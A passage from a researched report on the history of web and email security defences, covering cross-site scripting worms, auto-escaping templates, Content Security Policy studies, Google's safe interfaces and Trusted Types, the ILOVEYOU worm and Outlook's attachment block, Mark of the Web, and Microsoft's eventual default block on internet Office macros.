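Later sites made the same trade. A worm on Orkut, Google's social network, exploited a feature that let members add script content to their scrapbooks. Naraine reported in eWeek that Google had introduced the feature only recently. When another worm hit Twitter, co-founder Biz Stone compared it to Samy, according to InternetNews' *Twitter Still Under Siege by Worm*. The Twitter worm compromised only about 200 accounts, but the company was still fighting a fourth variant two days later.

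### Templates that escape automatically

Most sites build pages from templates, which are pages with blanks for the parts that change. At first, programmers had to remember to escape the text for each blank. With automatic escaping, the template system escapes everything unless a programmer tells it not to. Two popular web frameworks made this the default, Django in 2008 and Ruby on Rails in 2010. web.dev's *Prevent DOM-based cross-site scripting vulnerabilities with Trusted Types*, a guide for developers, now advises against building pages by joining strings, much as others advise for SQL.

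Kern noted in 2014 that most template systems still escaped every blank as if it were paragraph text, even inside links and scripts. A context-aware system treats each blank according to where it appears. Samuel, Saxena and Song described such a system in 2011, and Google then adopted a strict version in which programmers cannot switch the escaping off.

One of Google's largest applications, with more than 1,000 templates, moved to the strict version in early 2013. Google's staff recorded 31 cross-site scripting flaws in it during 2012, but four in the year to mid-2014 and none in the last six months of that period. In another large application, which was still moving to the strict version, the count fell from 21 to nine. Kern calls these results anecdotal, because an application's size and its programmers' training also affect the count. But the first application kept its templates and most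 of its features, so the strict version took away little of its usefulness.

Templates protect only the text that goes through them. If a programmer's script adds text to a page directly, the flaw can return.

### Content Security Policy and the 2016 study

Content Security Policy (CSP) could ban scripts inside pages without breaking existing sites, because each site chose whether to use it. Stamm, Sterne and Markham published the idea in 2010, and Firefox and Chromium shipped experimental versions in 2011. A site that uses CSP sends the browser a policy with each page. In the original design, the browser then ignores scripts written directly in the page and runs only those from a list of trusted hosts. If escaping fails and an attacker's script reaches the page, the browser still doesn't run it.

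In *CSP Is Dead, Long Live CSP!* (2016), Weichselbaum, Spagnuolo and colleagues at Google tested how much protection sites were getting from CSP. They searched an index of about 106 billion web addresses that Google's crawler had visited in the previous 20 days or so, and found policies on roughly 1.7 million hosts, under 0.2% of all hosts in the index. They merged identical policies, then used a program to check each one for known weaknesses.

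| Policies | Number | Share an attacker could bypass |
|---|---|---|
| All distinct policies | 26,011 | 94.72% |
| Those meant to stop scripts | 22,425 | 94.68% |
| Those with strict settings | 2,437 | 51.05% |

Counted by host, the result was worse: 99.34% of the hosts with a policy got no benefit from it against cross-site scripting.

Site owners had chosen to allow scripts written directly in the page in 87.63% of the policies meant to stop scripts. This was the most common weakness, and it removes the protection. The researchers suggest that without this exception, many sites would have had to rewrite large parts of their code.

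Strict policies didn't have this setting, but about half still failed, mostly because of their lists of trusted hosts. Some hosts serve data wrapped in a script and let the requester choose which function the script runs. This is useful to honest sites, but an attacker can use it to run commands from a trusted host. One such host is enough to defeat a policy, and the median policy trusted 12 hosts in total. Of the 15 hosts that sites listed most often, 14 could help an attacker, though two only in combination with another unsafe setting.

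Besides a weak policy, an attacker needs a flaw that lets a script into the page. The study didn't check for such flaws, so its figures don't show that 95% of the sites were open to attack. The true share of weak policies was probably higher than reported, because the program searched only for bypasses that it could find automatically. The researchers were also proposing a replacement for lists of trusted hosts, but their interest in replacing them can't explain the main result, because anyone can read in a policy whether it allows scripts in the page.

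The replacement uses a nonce, a new random value that the site creates for each page. The site attaches it to its own scripts, and the browser runs only scripts that carry it. An attacker can't predict the value, so a script planted in a comment won't run. Google had tried the older method on Google Maps Activities, an application with 4 million monthly users. Its programmers had to make five major changes to the policy in 2015, and the list grew to 15 long entries, one of which still let attackers through. They switched to nonces without rewriting any code, because their scripts already carried them, and didn't need to change the policy again.

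Other sites found the work much harder. In *Complex Security Policy*, Roth, Barron and colleagues used the Internet Archive to track the policies of 10,000 highly ranked domains over time, and described a long struggle to restrict content with CSP. Some lists of trusted hosts included misspelt or expired domain names, which an attacker could register.

### Google's compulsory safe interfaces

CSP limits the damage from a programmer's mistake. In early 2018 Google began to make such mistakes difficult to commit in the first place, with rules that covered all its JavaScript, the main language for scripts in web pages. Wang, Bangert and Kern, in *If It's Not Secure, It Should Not Compile*, explain how the rules work. Browsers have many functions that will insert any string into a page or run it. Google wrote safe versions that accept only values with a special label, such as "SafeHtml" for markup.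 A value can get the label if:

- a programmer wrote it into the program as fixed text
- a sanitiser has cleaned it
- an approved template produced it
- a security expert has reviewed an exception.

The compiler rejects any new code that uses the unsafe functions and often suggests a correction. This prevents even programmers who know nothing about cross-site scripting from releasing code with the usual mistakes.

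Google exempted old code automatically, because making everyone rewrite it at once would have halted other work. By the end of 2020, under 1% of more than a million files were still exempt. Over five months in 2018 and 2019, programmers submitted around 10,000 JavaScript changes a week but asked for fewer than eight security reviews a week on average, so the rules evidently seldom stopped anyone from building what they wanted.

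In one product that adopted the rules early, outsiders reported ten in-browser flaws through Google's reward scheme in the year before the change, two in the year of the change and one in the year after. These numbers are small, and the team was unusually keen. Across the company, in-browser flaws fell as a share of serious reports, but Google was introducing other defences at the same time. Old code that was exempt from the rules provides better evidence. The amount of it was shrinking, yet it accounted for a growing share of in-browser flaws, as one would expect if new code had largely stopped producing them.

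Google has since reported that cross-site scripting flaws in its services fell more than tenfold over about a decade. By the end it was running more applications and paying larger rewards, which should have increased the number of reports. The hundreds of applications built on its safest frameworks together had less than one report a year over three years. Google is describing its own success, and its count omits flaws that nobody reported. Even so, changes in reporting are unlikely to explain such a large fall.

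The approach takes few people to run for a company of Google's size. In comments to the US standards agency NIST, Google said that about a dozen security engineers can oversee the work of more than ten thousand developers.

### Trusted Types

Google's rules check code while programmers are preparing it, and they miss some cases. Trusted Types, which Google proposed in 2019, builds a similar check into the browser. When a site turns it on, about 60 risky functions stop accepting plain strings and accept only values that have passed through rules the site's developers wrote. A reviewer looking for in-browser flaws can then concentrate on those rules and skip most of the site's code.

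Kotowicz (2021), in *Trusted Types*, reported that 130 Google services had adopted the mechanism and that nobody had yet found an in-browser flaw in any of them. Over half of the cross-site scripting flaws reported to Google were in-browser flaws. Kotowicz also studied the in-browser flaws that Google's compile-time checks had missed, and estimated that Trusted Types would have prevented at least 61% of them. Many of the rest came from faulty sanitisers. The browser can require text to go through a sanitiser, but it can't guarantee that the sanitiser works.

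When Microsoft adopted Trusted Types in its code editor, Visual Studio Code, an automatic tool found 108 violations in nearly a million lines of code, and three-quarters of them were trivial to fix. Facebook's early tests on its main application turned up a long tail of violations. Outside such companies, Kotowicz found only a small number of sites using Trusted Types in 2021.

Browser support was one obstacle to adopting Trusted Types. URIports' *Beyond script-src* dates support in Chrome and Edge to May 2020, in Safari to September 2025 and in Firefox to February 2026. web.dev's *February 2026 Baseline monthly digest* (2026) lists Trusted Types among the features that had become available in every major browser. But websites don't get it by default, and each site still has to turn it on and fix whatever breaks.

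Mozilla's *Goodbye innerHTML, Hello setHTML* (2026) describes an easier step in the same version of Firefox. Developers can replace the widely used innerHTML, which inserts raw markup, with setHTML, which sanitises the markup first. The browser supplies the sanitiser, so developers no longer have to write or choose one. They still have to find and replace innerHTML in their code.

### One codebase and everyone else's

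Google could enforce its rules because it controls nearly everything its websites run. Wang and colleagues say their approach is practical there because Google has compulsory code review, a single code repository that a small security team can search, designated owners who must approve changes to particular files, and one set of build tools for all its code. They argue that a single project can use the method without all of this, and Google has released much of the software for free.

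Almost none of those conditions hold for a small shop's website. Its owner may have bought a design from one company, added plug-ins from ten others and pasted in scripts for advertising and payments. Nobody reviews all that code together or can stop a supplier from releasing an unsafe update. If the owner turned on Trusted Types and the checkout stopped working, turning it off again would be the sensible commercial decision. The owner can use the same fix as Google but would give up much more usefulness by doing so.

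Official pressure has therefore focused on the companies that write software for others. CISA and FBI's alert *Malicious Cyber Actors Use Cross-Site Scripting Vulnerability to Compromise Systems* (17 September 2024) says manufacturers have had effective solutions for more than twenty years and still release products with these flaws. It asks executives to have past flaws reviewed, as the agencies' SQL injection alert did six months earlier, and recommends modern frameworks that escape text automatically. The twenty-year claim is fair for a comment inserted into a paragraph but too harsh for the in-browser form, since no browser had Trusted Types until 2020 and developers could not rely on it everywhere until 2026.

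| Date | Pages built on the server | Pages changed in the browser |
|---|---|---|
| First public description | February 2000 | 2005 |
| First mass harm | October 2005 | Not established |
| Structural fix available | 2011, with context-aware escaping | 2020 in Chrome and Edge; February 2026 in all major browsers |
| Common use | About 2010 for basic escaping in new frameworks; no clear date for context-aware escaping | Not yet |
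| Measured decline | Good evidence only at Google | Good evidence only at Google |

Basic escaping spread quickly once attacks became serious, and was a normal part of new frameworks about five years after the Samy worm. Defences against SQL injection took seven or eight years to reach the same point. But parameterised queries prevented nearly all SQL injection, while links, scripts, formatted text and changes made in the browser needed further measures beyond basic escaping. More than twenty years after Samy, most sites still lack some of those measures. Google has nearly contained the problem in its own services, but a shop owner who installs every update may still be running a plug-in that lets a customer's review run as code on the page.

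## Email attachments that run as programs

A program attached to an email, unlike a script planted in a web page, does nothing until the recipient opens it. In the late 1990s, many people double-clicked attachments without knowing they were starting a program. After the outbreak of May 2000, Microsoft took only about a year to build protection into new copies of its Outlook mail program. Worms that mail themselves from one inbox to the next are now rare, but attackers still use email to get into organisations.

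### What a double click did

People emailed each other letters, photographs and small programs, and opened them all in the same way. Andersen and Abella (2004), in *Part 4*, of Microsoft's guide to a Windows update, describe how Outlook Express, the free mail program that came with Windows, had handled attachments until then. Opening one set off these steps:

1. The mail program saved the attachment as a temporary file.
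2. It handed the file to Windows with a general request to open it.
3. Windows used the ending of the file's name to decide what to do. For ".txt" it started a text editor, and for ".jpg" a picture viewer.
4. If the ending belonged to a program or script, such as ".exe" or ".vbs", Windows ran it.

The program then had all the user's rights. It could change or delete the user's files and give commands to Outlook, the mail program in Microsoft's Office package. Outlook let other programs, including worms, read the address book and send messages. This made it easy to automate office work, and Microsoft (2000) said that customers and partners had built thousands of custom systems on features like these.

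This is an indirect form of injection, because the attacker's code runs only after the recipient clicks. It is hard to blame the recipient, since the same double click opened a letter or started a program. The main clue to which would happen was the ending of the file's name, which Windows did not always show. The University of Queensland (2000) warned that the ".vbs" in "LOVE-LETTER-FOR-YOU.TXT.vbs" might not appear on the screen, leaving what looked like the name of a plain text file.

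### The ILOVEYOU outbreak

The ILOVEYOU worm, which spread as an email attachment, surfaced in Asia on 4 May 2000. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2000), testimony to the US Senate by the federal government's auditors, describes how it worked. When a recipient ran the attachment, the worm used Outlook to mail copies to everyone in the recipient's address books, so the next victims received what looked like a love letter from someone they knew. The worm also overwrote picture, music and video files with copies of itself and tried to install a program that stole passwords.

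ILOVEYOU emailed itself to every address in a victim's address book during the working week. Melissa, an earlier worm that spread in Word documents, had used only the first 50 addresses and had started on a weekend. ILOVEYOU needed no programming error in Windows or Outlook. Levy (2000) said in *ILOVEYOU worm*, a post to a security mailing list, that it "exploits no new flaws".

Filters did poorly. Many US agencies blocked messages that mentioned ILOVEYOU, and some also blocked warnings about the worm. Other people soon released versions with different subject lines, such as "Mother's Day" and "VIRUS ALERT!!!", which got past the filters. The Defense Department counted at least 14 versions.

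The infection figures come from victims who reported to the CERT Coordination Center, which had officially warned about cross-site scripting three months earlier. By 6 p.m. on the first day, it had received more than 400 reports involving over 420,000 computers. Four days later, according to CERT/CC (2000), over 650 sites had reported more than 500,000 affected systems. Nobody counted the true total, but it was probably higher, because many victims would not have reported to an American security centre.

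The cost estimates are much weaker. Early figures ran from $100 million to over $10 billion worldwide, and GAO said it had no basis for judging the overall loss. Lost working time is hard to price, and companies rarely disclose everything they lose. The hours that agencies recorded are more reliable, though they cover only part of the harm:

| US agency | Recorded effect |
|---|---|
| Department of Labor | Over 2,800 hours of staff and contractor time on recovery |
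| Veterans Health Administration | 7 million messages; about 240 hours on recovery |
| Health and Human Services | About 3 million messages; some offices had email disruption for up to six days |
| NASA | At least 1,000 damaged files, not all recovered |
| Department of Justice | About 98 hours on cleanup |

The number of infected messages an agency received was evidently a poor guide to the damage. Several agencies, including the Department of Justice, credited training for the fact that their staff received many infected messages but opened few. Training helped each agency, but the worm could keep spreading as long as a small share of recipients somewhere opened it.

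### The Outlook security update

Microsoft had already released a milder remedy, the *Outlook E-mail Attachment Security Update*, in June 1999. It warned users about risky attachments and made them save the files to disk before opening them, but users could still run them. Computerworld's *Microsoft Secures Outlook* (2000) reported that the company had been reluctant to build in stronger protection because it feared Outlook would lose much of its appeal and usefulness.

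Microsoft weighed that trade-off differently after ILOVEYOU. On 15 May 2000, eleven days after the outbreak began, the company announced what one of its executives called "the unprecedented step of limiting certain popular functionality". Directions on Microsoft's *New Outlook Patch Prevents Spread of E-Mail-Based Viruses* (2000), an analysts' report, listed potential legal liability among Microsoft's reasons.

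The release of Microsoft's Outlook security update slipped from late May to June. Nextgov's *Microsoft to delay security patch* (2000) attributed the first delay to customer feedback, which led Microsoft to give administrators more control over what Outlook blocked. Compatibility tests delayed the update further. Redmond Channel Partner's *Outlook Security Update Now Available* (2000) announced the finished version on 8 June.

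Microsoft's *OL2000*, a support article, explains what the update did:

- Outlook refused access to attachments of types that could contain code. A revised list from August 2001 had 38 types, including programs, scripts, screen savers, shortcuts and Access databases. Users could not open, save or print these files, and Outlook dropped them from forwarded messages.
- If another program tried to read the address book or send mail, Outlook asked the user for permission.
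- Outlook applied stricter security settings to formatted messages, which switched off scripts inside them.

The attachment block came close to a structural fix. It stopped every script file, including those carrying new worms, so changing the subject line no longer helped an attacker. But it depended on a list of dangerous types, which had the same weakness as the list of forbidden file names that Hardy considered for the compiler at Tymshare. If a newly installed program used a file type that Microsoft had not listed, Outlook let files of that type through until an administrator added it to the list. Microsoft's *Taking Steps to Secure Outlook* later put the number of blocked types at 71. The list is still growing. Microsoft's *Update to Default blocked file types in Outlook web* (2025) added two more types.

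Word documents were not on the original list, although Melissa had spread in one. Blocking them would have made email far less useful to offices. *Virus protection* (Collins, 2000), a mailing-list post, passed on a newsletter's account that Microsoft left them out because people could turn on macro protection in Word itself. The newsletter pointed out that the update did not check whether they had.

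### What users lost

Bekker (2000), in *Microsoft Releases "Love Bug" Fix*, warned that the update might affect users more than the worms had. Some losses were minor, such as animated greeting cards, but others were harder to accept. Karenware (2000) complained that software companies could no longer easily email programs and patches to customers, and that people lost access to attachments of blocked types already in their inboxes.

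The address-book prompts interfered with legitimate software. Customer-management systems and programs that copied contacts to a handheld organiser now needed the user's approval, according to Enterprise Systems Journal's *Microsoft Patches Outlook for Better or Worse* (2000). Microsoft's *Description of known issues with the Outlook E-mail Security Update* gives the example of a personalised mailing to 100 people. The user could allow access to the address book for ten minutes at a time, but had to approve each message separately after a five-second wait, so the mailing took more than eight minutes of clicking.

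Outlook could not distinguish a legitimate mailing from a worm, because both read addresses and sent messages in quick succession. ILOVEYOU had used the same feature that made Outlook useful to businesses. Blocking emailed programs inconvenienced most people less than restricting this feature, because they seldom needed to receive a program by email and the sender could put it in a ZIP file, a compressed package that Outlook still let users save.

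Much of the anger was about how Microsoft had packaged the fix. People whose mail was not stored on a Microsoft Exchange server, including most home users, could not shorten the list of blocked file types. Nobody could remove the update without uninstalling Outlook or all of Office. A network manager at the Massachusetts education department told Computerworld that installing the update on the department's computers would be "a nightmare". An analyst at the research firm Gartner said Microsoft had rushed it out to answer criticism.

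Microsoft, in contrast, told Nextgov that a growing number of users would give up such features for better security (*Microsoft Outlook patch delayed again*, 2000). Microsoft had an interest in saying so, and customers could still choose not to install the update. In November 2000, LWN carried a CERT summary of current threats that included a new variant of the ILOVEYOU worm.

The choice largely disappeared with Outlook 2002, which went on sale in 2001. According to Microsoft, that version included attachment blocking and the address-book prompts by default. People who kept Outlook 97, 98 or 2000 still had to find and install an update.

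### Later worms and blocking on mail servers

The Anna Kournikova worm of February 2001 was a script disguised as a photograph of the tennis player, and it used Outlook's address book much as ILOVEYOU had. The update already blocked that type of file, so the worm spread largely among people who had not installed the update.

Sobig in 2003 and MyDoom in January 2004 each carried their own code for sending mail and collected addresses from files on the victim's disk. They did not need Outlook to spread, so its prompts never appeared. The attachment block had been tolerable for honest senders because it exempted ZIP files, and MyDoom could travel in those too. Attackers still needed someone to open an attachment, but they had stopped using the features that Microsoft had restricted.

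Mail providers could protect people whose own software was out of date. In May 2000, Yahoo hired the antivirus company Symantec to scan attachments in Yahoo Mail, and the carmaker Ford signed up for an outside service to protect its email. Scanning can miss a new worm, but an administrator can also block whole types of file for every mailbox on a server at once. Microsoft's *Changes to Outlook on the web blocked file extensions and MIME types* lists Python programs and virtual disks among the restricted types.

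### The Mark of the Web

In August 2004, Microsoft moved part of the defence into Windows with Service Pack 2, a large free update to Windows XP. A mail program could now pass an attachment to a shared safety check in Windows instead of simply asking Windows to open it. IT World Canada reported that a test version either blocked emailed programs or made the recipient confirm before opening them. Microsoft's *Part 5* adds that the warning also named the publisher for some file types.

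The same update introduced a label, called the Mark of the Web, for files from outside. When a user saved an attachment or download, Windows attached a small hidden record called Zone.Identifier to it, according to ITPro Today's *Dealing with XP SP2's Security Warning Dialog Boxes*. On the blog text/plain (2016), Eric Lawrence explains that the label contains a number for the file's source, with 3 meaning the internet.

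A number reveals less than a full web address. Another form of the mark, used in saved web pages, did include the address, and attackers found they could collect passwords by searching Google for these marks. Microsoft later decided the extra information was worth the risk, and Windows 10 records the addresses too.

The mark stays with the file after it leaves the mail program. Without it, Windows could not distinguish a stranger's program saved last week from one the user had written. When someone opens a marked program from a folder, current versions of Windows check its reputation, pass it to any antivirus scanner, examine its digital signature and ask for confirmation. The user can still receive and run programs, so this approach sacrifices much less usefulness than Outlook's attachment block. However, it again leaves the final decision to the user, who might have opened the ILOVEYOU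 worm's attachment.

Lawrence's blog calls the mark "valuable, but fragile". Every program that saves files from the internet has to add it. Outlook 2010 added the mark when a user saved an attachment from the menu, but not when the user dragged the attachment to a folder. Copying a file to a USB stick with an older storage format removes the mark, and users can remove it themselves. Windows also skips the checks when a user starts the program by typing a command into a terminal. Attackers later found container files that could lose the mark.

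### Email attacks in 2025

| Date | Attachments that run as programs |
|---|---|
| First public description | No later than June 1999, with Microsoft's first update |
| First mass harm | May 2000 |
| Structural fix available | June 2000, with gaps |
| Common use | 2001 in new copies of Outlook; 2004 in Windows XP |
| Measured decline | Worms now rare, but no consistent count |

The fix came into common use one to four years after mass harm, compared with seven or eight for SQL injection. Microsoft could change the default for everyone who bought its next version, whereas each website owner had to repair their own code. The short interval makes the fix look slightly more successful than it was, because the fix did not cover Word documents or ZIP files.

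A worm built like ILOVEYOU would fail against an up-to-date mail program. It is harder to say how much of the decline in such worms the Outlook update caused, because server blocking and the changes to Windows came soon afterwards, and criminals who want to stay in a network unnoticed have little use for a worm that floods it with email.

Email is still a substantial route of attack, though estimates of its share vary. Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) covers more than 22,000 data breaches, most from 2025. Phishing, in which an attacker tricks someone with a deceptive message sent by email, text or another channel, was the way in for 16% of breaches, against 31% for software vulnerabilities. In Google's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026), which draws on investigations by its security firm Mandiant, email phishing accounted for 6% of initial infections in 2025, down from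 14% in 2024. SecurityWeek gives 22% for 2022. Such a steep fall suggests a real change, but email's share can also shrink because other routes are growing. Mandiant's data also covers only the incidents it is called in to investigate.

Most hostile emails no longer carry a program. According to Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, 80% of the attacks that email security systems blocked were plain phishing, 10% contained malware, and 5% tried to get the victim to telephone the attacker. A recipient who types a password into a fake login page gives the attacker access without running anything, so blocking file types cannot prevent it.

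Attackers have also found another way to get users to run malware. In an attack called ClickFix, a web page imitates a test for proving that a visitor is human, then tells the visitor to paste a command into a terminal. The command downloads the malware. ClickFix made up only 2.7% of the attacks blocked in browsers in Verizon's data, but it gets around attachment blocking because the victim runs the command directly.

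## Office macros and the 27 years before they were blocked by default

Outlook's attachment block still let through Word documents, along with any macros (small programs) inside them. The first macro virus to spread widely appeared in 1995. Microsoft did not block macros in files from the internet by default until 2022, and for most of those 27 years it relied on the person opening the file to judge whether the macro was safe.

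### A document that carries a program

Macros save office workers from repeating the same steps. One macro might save a workbook under a name that includes the time, as in IT Brew's *After some block and forth, Microsoft stops Office macros by default* (2022). Another might fetch the latest sales figures from a company database into a spreadsheet. Ducklin's article for the security company Sophos, *At last! Office macros from the internet to be blocked by default* (2022), explains that a macro could also take over a menu command, for example to stop people printing confidential documents by mistake. Office ran some macros as soon as anyone opened the document.

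Office macros can download files, create programs and run system commands, all with features that Office has had since 1997 (Lagadec, *Macro Pest Control*). In *Who Needs to Exploit Vulnerabilities When You Have Macros?*, a post for the CERT Coordination Center, Dormann (2016) demonstrated this with a Word document whose one-line macro started the Windows calculator. An attacker could start a malicious program in the same way.

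Someone who opens an invoice doesn't expect it to install anything. Many people had learned to be careful with programs from strangers, but Ducklin estimated that they exchanged documents hundreds or thousands of times more often than programs.

Macros also appealed to attackers because they use a feature that Microsoft built into Office on purpose, so they work almost everywhere. An attack on a programming error may work only on certain versions of Windows and Office, as Dormann points out.

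### Concept and the first warnings

Until 1995, viruses spread only in files that contained programs. On 6 September that year, The Christian Science Monitor's *New Kind of Virus Riles Fanfare for Windows 95* described one that spread in Word documents. The virus, Concept, ran when someone opened an infected document. According to F-Secure, it copied itself into the template that Word uses for all documents, then infected every document the user saved with "Save As". It worked on both Windows and Macs.

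The Concept virus did little damage. It contained a macro that never ran, with the comment "That's enough to prove my point". Microsoft itself had accidentally distributed the virus on a CD-ROM for hardware manufacturers, and one of its managers called Concept "a wake-up call". At that point, under 0.5% of the Word users who phoned Microsoft for help were reporting it, but F-Secure describes it as extremely widespread from 1995 to 1997.

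The idea was easy to copy because Word's macro language was a form of BASIC, a language designed for beginners. Microsoft's first protection tool recognised only Concept, so it missed the macro viruses that followed.

Word 97 had a more general defence. Whenever a document contained macros, Word warned that some macros carry viruses. Microsoft's support article *WD97* quotes the warning, which told users to enable the macros if they were sure the document came from "a trusted source". The warning was on by default, and Dormann considers it fairly clear. At first, Word gave no warning if the macro was in a separate template linked to the document, but Microsoft fixed this with a patch.

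The advice itself was a bigger problem, because a virus like Concept travels in documents that colleagues and customers have written themselves and send in good faith. The recipient could be right to trust the sender and still get infected.

Security companies wanted Microsoft to let customers install Office without macros, or at least turn them off reliably. Ducklin recalls that Microsoft always refused, although the vast majority of users had no need for macros. Microsoft argued that customers and reviewers judge software by what it does when they first install it, and that competitors could describe Office as a cheap product without macros if they were off. Ducklin, who worked for a company that sold protection against macro viruses, calls Microsoft's position understandable, but admits to simplifying the argument.

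### Melissa and signed macros

Melissa, released on 26 March 1999, used a Word macro to email copies of the infected document through Outlook. The flood of messages disrupted about a million email accounts, and some organisations shut down their email. The FBI put the cost at $80 million, while *Microsoft Office Macro Warnings* (Gutfleisch, Peiffer et al., 2021) cites an estimate of nearly half a billion dollars. Word 97 displayed a warning, but enough people enabled the macro anyway for Melissa to spread.

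Microsoft was already working on a different approach for Office 2000. In a white paper published that March, Microsoft (1999) explained that macro writers could now add a digital signature so recipients could see who made the macro. A week after Melissa, Microsoft also announced that two antivirus companies would build scanners that worked with Office 2000.

Signatures made it possible to block macros without asking the user each time. Office had three main security levels:

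- High: Office ran only signed macros from sources on a trusted list, and disabled all others.
- Medium: Office asked the user about each document that contained macros.
- Low: Office ran every macro without a warning.

Sources disagree about the default macro security level in Office 2000. Microsoft's *5-Minute Security Advisor* gives Medium. O'Reilly's *Office 2000 Security* gives High, and Lagadec also says that Office 2000 disabled unsigned macros by default. Microsoft confirms that High was the default in Office XP, released in 2001.

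The High setting was close to a structural fix. It stopped a stranger's unsigned macro in an ordinary emailed document from running, however persuasive the email. But it also disabled unsigned macros written by a company's own staff, which made Office much less useful, and many organisations evidently found this too strict. Microsoft's *Overview of security in the 2007 Office system* says that most IT departments had chosen a compromise in which Office asked the user. Most users then dismissed the warning to get on with their work, and treated files from the internet the same as files from colleagues.

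Macro viruses faded anyway, and Lagadec dates the quiet period from 2004 to 2013. Ducklin partly credits changes that made it harder for a macro to copy itself into clean documents. Even with those changes, a criminal could still write one harmful document and email it to thousands of people.

### The Enable Content button

With Office 2007, Microsoft tried to stop interrupting users. A document opened immediately with its macros disabled, and a bar at the top showed that some content was off. Users who needed the macros could click the bar, read about the risk and enable them. They could also put files in a "Trusted Location", a folder whose documents ran macros without a warning.

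One of Microsoft's stated principles was to avoid asking users questions they might not be able to answer. Yet the new design in Office 2007 still let users run an unsigned macro from a stranger, which Office XP's default had not allowed. Microsoft's comparison of the two systems matches the 2007 default with the old Medium level. Gutfleisch and colleagues consider the change a downgrade that allowed macro viruses to return.

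Office 2010 made macros even easier to enable. Its bar had one obvious button, "Enable Content", and showed an explanation of what could go wrong only if users clicked on the words "Macros have been disabled". Dormann calls this "a step backwards". Dormann, a professional security analyst, did not notice that the words were clickable until the article was almost finished.

Attackers designed their documents around this button. The text might claim that the reader had to enable content to view the document properly, with an arrow pointing at the button. To the recipient, this looked like a display problem with an easy fix.

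Some criminals also used the telephone. ITPro Today's *Attackers Seek New Strategies to Improve Macros' Effectiveness* describes a campaign that sent people fake receipts for a subscription they had never bought, with a number to call to cancel. The person who answered directed callers to a website to download a Word document, then talked them through enabling its macros.

Protected View, another defence in Office 2010, opened files from the internet in a restricted mode that kept attackers from exploiting programming errors. The user had to click "Enable Editing" to change the document. If the file contained a macro, the "Enable Content" button appeared next.

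Gutfleisch and colleagues tested how people responded to these two prompts in Office 2019. They told 36 volunteers that the study was about the speed of an Outlook add-on, and asked them to play an executive assistant working through 14 emails. Several emails from the assistant's boss came with macros attached, as did several phishing emails. The volunteers knew that the fictional company had recently suffered a security breach, but 23 of them (63.9%) still enabled at least one macro that they did not need.

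The group was small and recruited through friends and relatives, and the volunteers may have been more careful on their own computers than they were on the researchers' computer. But about half were meant to have significant IT skills, and interviews revealed that most of the 36 did not understand how macros work or what the risks are. The researchers suspect that Protected View made things worse by training people to click a button in a yellow bar whenever they wanted to start work. Approval prompts in AI agents could create the same habit.

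Criminals had returned to macros by 2014. Lagadec lists half a dozen kinds of malware that used them over the next three years. Gutfleisch and colleagues date the spread of Emotet to 2014, and US and German authorities came to regard it as the world's most dangerous malware. eWEEK's *Document Macro Malware on the Rebound* reports that Cisco had counted an average of 14.2 million malicious attachments a day over 18 months, but 24.3 million a day over the last six. Those figures include attachments without macros, so they support the trend only loosely. By June 2016, the revival was serious enough that the US government issued a warning, CISA's *Increased Risks from Macro-Based Malware* (2016).

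### A better block that was off by default

Microsoft already had a better defence by then. *Throwback Thursday* (Martin, 2016) reported in March 2016 that Office 2016 now let administrators block macros in all files from the internet. Users could not override the block with a click. The setting relied on the Mark of the Web, the label that Windows puts on such files, so unlike the old High level, it could distinguish them from a company's own files and leave those macros alone.

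This structural fix sacrificed much less usefulness, but administrators had to turn it on. Microsoft's current guide for administrators, *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office*, recommends the setting for most users but notes that such policies are not available in the subscription for smaller businesses. Dormann had argued that most organisations would lose little even under a broader ban. In a company of 10,000 people where only ten in the finance department need macros, the administrator can disable them for the other 9,990.

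Microsoft's *Block suspicious macros in Office on Windows 10 S* describes the block as the default for Office subscribers on Windows 10 S, a restricted edition of Windows. All other users kept the "Enable Content" button.

According to Sophos data in ITPro Today, Office documents with malicious macros grew to more than a third of all malicious attachments in the second half of 2020, and reached almost 80% at one point in September. These shares can change sharply when one large gang starts or stops sending email, so the September figure is probably a peak rather than the normal level.

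Defenders still hesitated to call for a complete ban. Chester Wisniewski, a scientist at Sophos, once said publicly that nobody needed macros and was "quickly corrected by about 10,000 people". Kilian Englert of the security firm Varonis also thought disabling them outright was impractical.

Macros were still a major route of attack at the start of 2022. The security firm Expel, cited by IT Brew, found that attackers got in through macro-enabled Word documents or zipped scripts in 82% of the incidents it considered likely to lead to ransomware. The figure doesn't separate the two methods.

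### February to July 2022

In February 2022, Microsoft announced that Office would block VBA macros in files from the internet by default. VBA had been the main macro language since 1997. Microsoft had announced a block on an older kind, Excel 4 macros, in October 2021. The VBA block reached testers of a preview version of Office on 12 April 2022.

In early July, Microsoft withdrew the block without a public announcement. After people noticed, the company said it had acted "following user feedback" and that the change was temporary, according to Malwarebytes (2022). Security experts protested. Sophos' *That didn't last* pointed out that businesses could still have used macros for their own documents with the block in place.

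Microsoft announced on 20 July that it was resuming the block, and the new default began to reach ordinary subscribers on 27 July. Computer Weekly's *Cyber criminals pivot away from macros as Microsoft changes bite* (2022) noted that the company never explained exactly what the complaints had been. Its revised instructions added advice for people who kept files on a shared network drive or on SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service. Office Watch's *Inside the Office VBA/Mark of the Web changes* (2022) counted about a thousand additional words, mostly a table of ways to get around the block for files that people wanted to open. The complaints most likely arose because Office had been blocking some companies' own shared files and their administrators did not know how to exempt them.

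Large organisations often take updates more slowly. Those on a monthly schedule got the block in October 2022, and those on the slowest schedule in January 2023. Microsoft extended the block to Publisher in February 2023 and to Project in August 2024.

### What Office blocked and what it still allowed

The block applies to VBA macros in files that carry the Mark of the Web. It covers Word, Excel, PowerPoint, Access, Visio, Publisher and Project, but only on Windows. Office for Macs, phones and web browsers is not included. When someone opens a marked file in the subscription version, Office goes through these steps:

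1. If the file is in a Trusted Location, the macros run.
2. If a publisher that the computer trusts has signed the macros, they run.
3. If the administrator has set a policy on macros, Office follows it.
4. If the user enabled this file's macros before the new default arrived, they run.
5. In all other cases, Office blocks the macros and displays a warning with a "Learn More" button.

The block disables only the macros. The user can still open and read the document, so most people lose little. Anyone who needs the macros can close the document, open its properties in Windows and tick a box marked "Unblock", which removes the mark. Ducklin predicted that criminals would start giving their victims directions for this longer procedure.

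Files without the mark still get the old bar with its "Enable Content" button. These files include documents that Microsoft's OneDrive service copies to the computer automatically. A criminal who could deliver a document without the mark could therefore still try to persuade the recipient to click the button, as before 2022.

### Proofpoint's count

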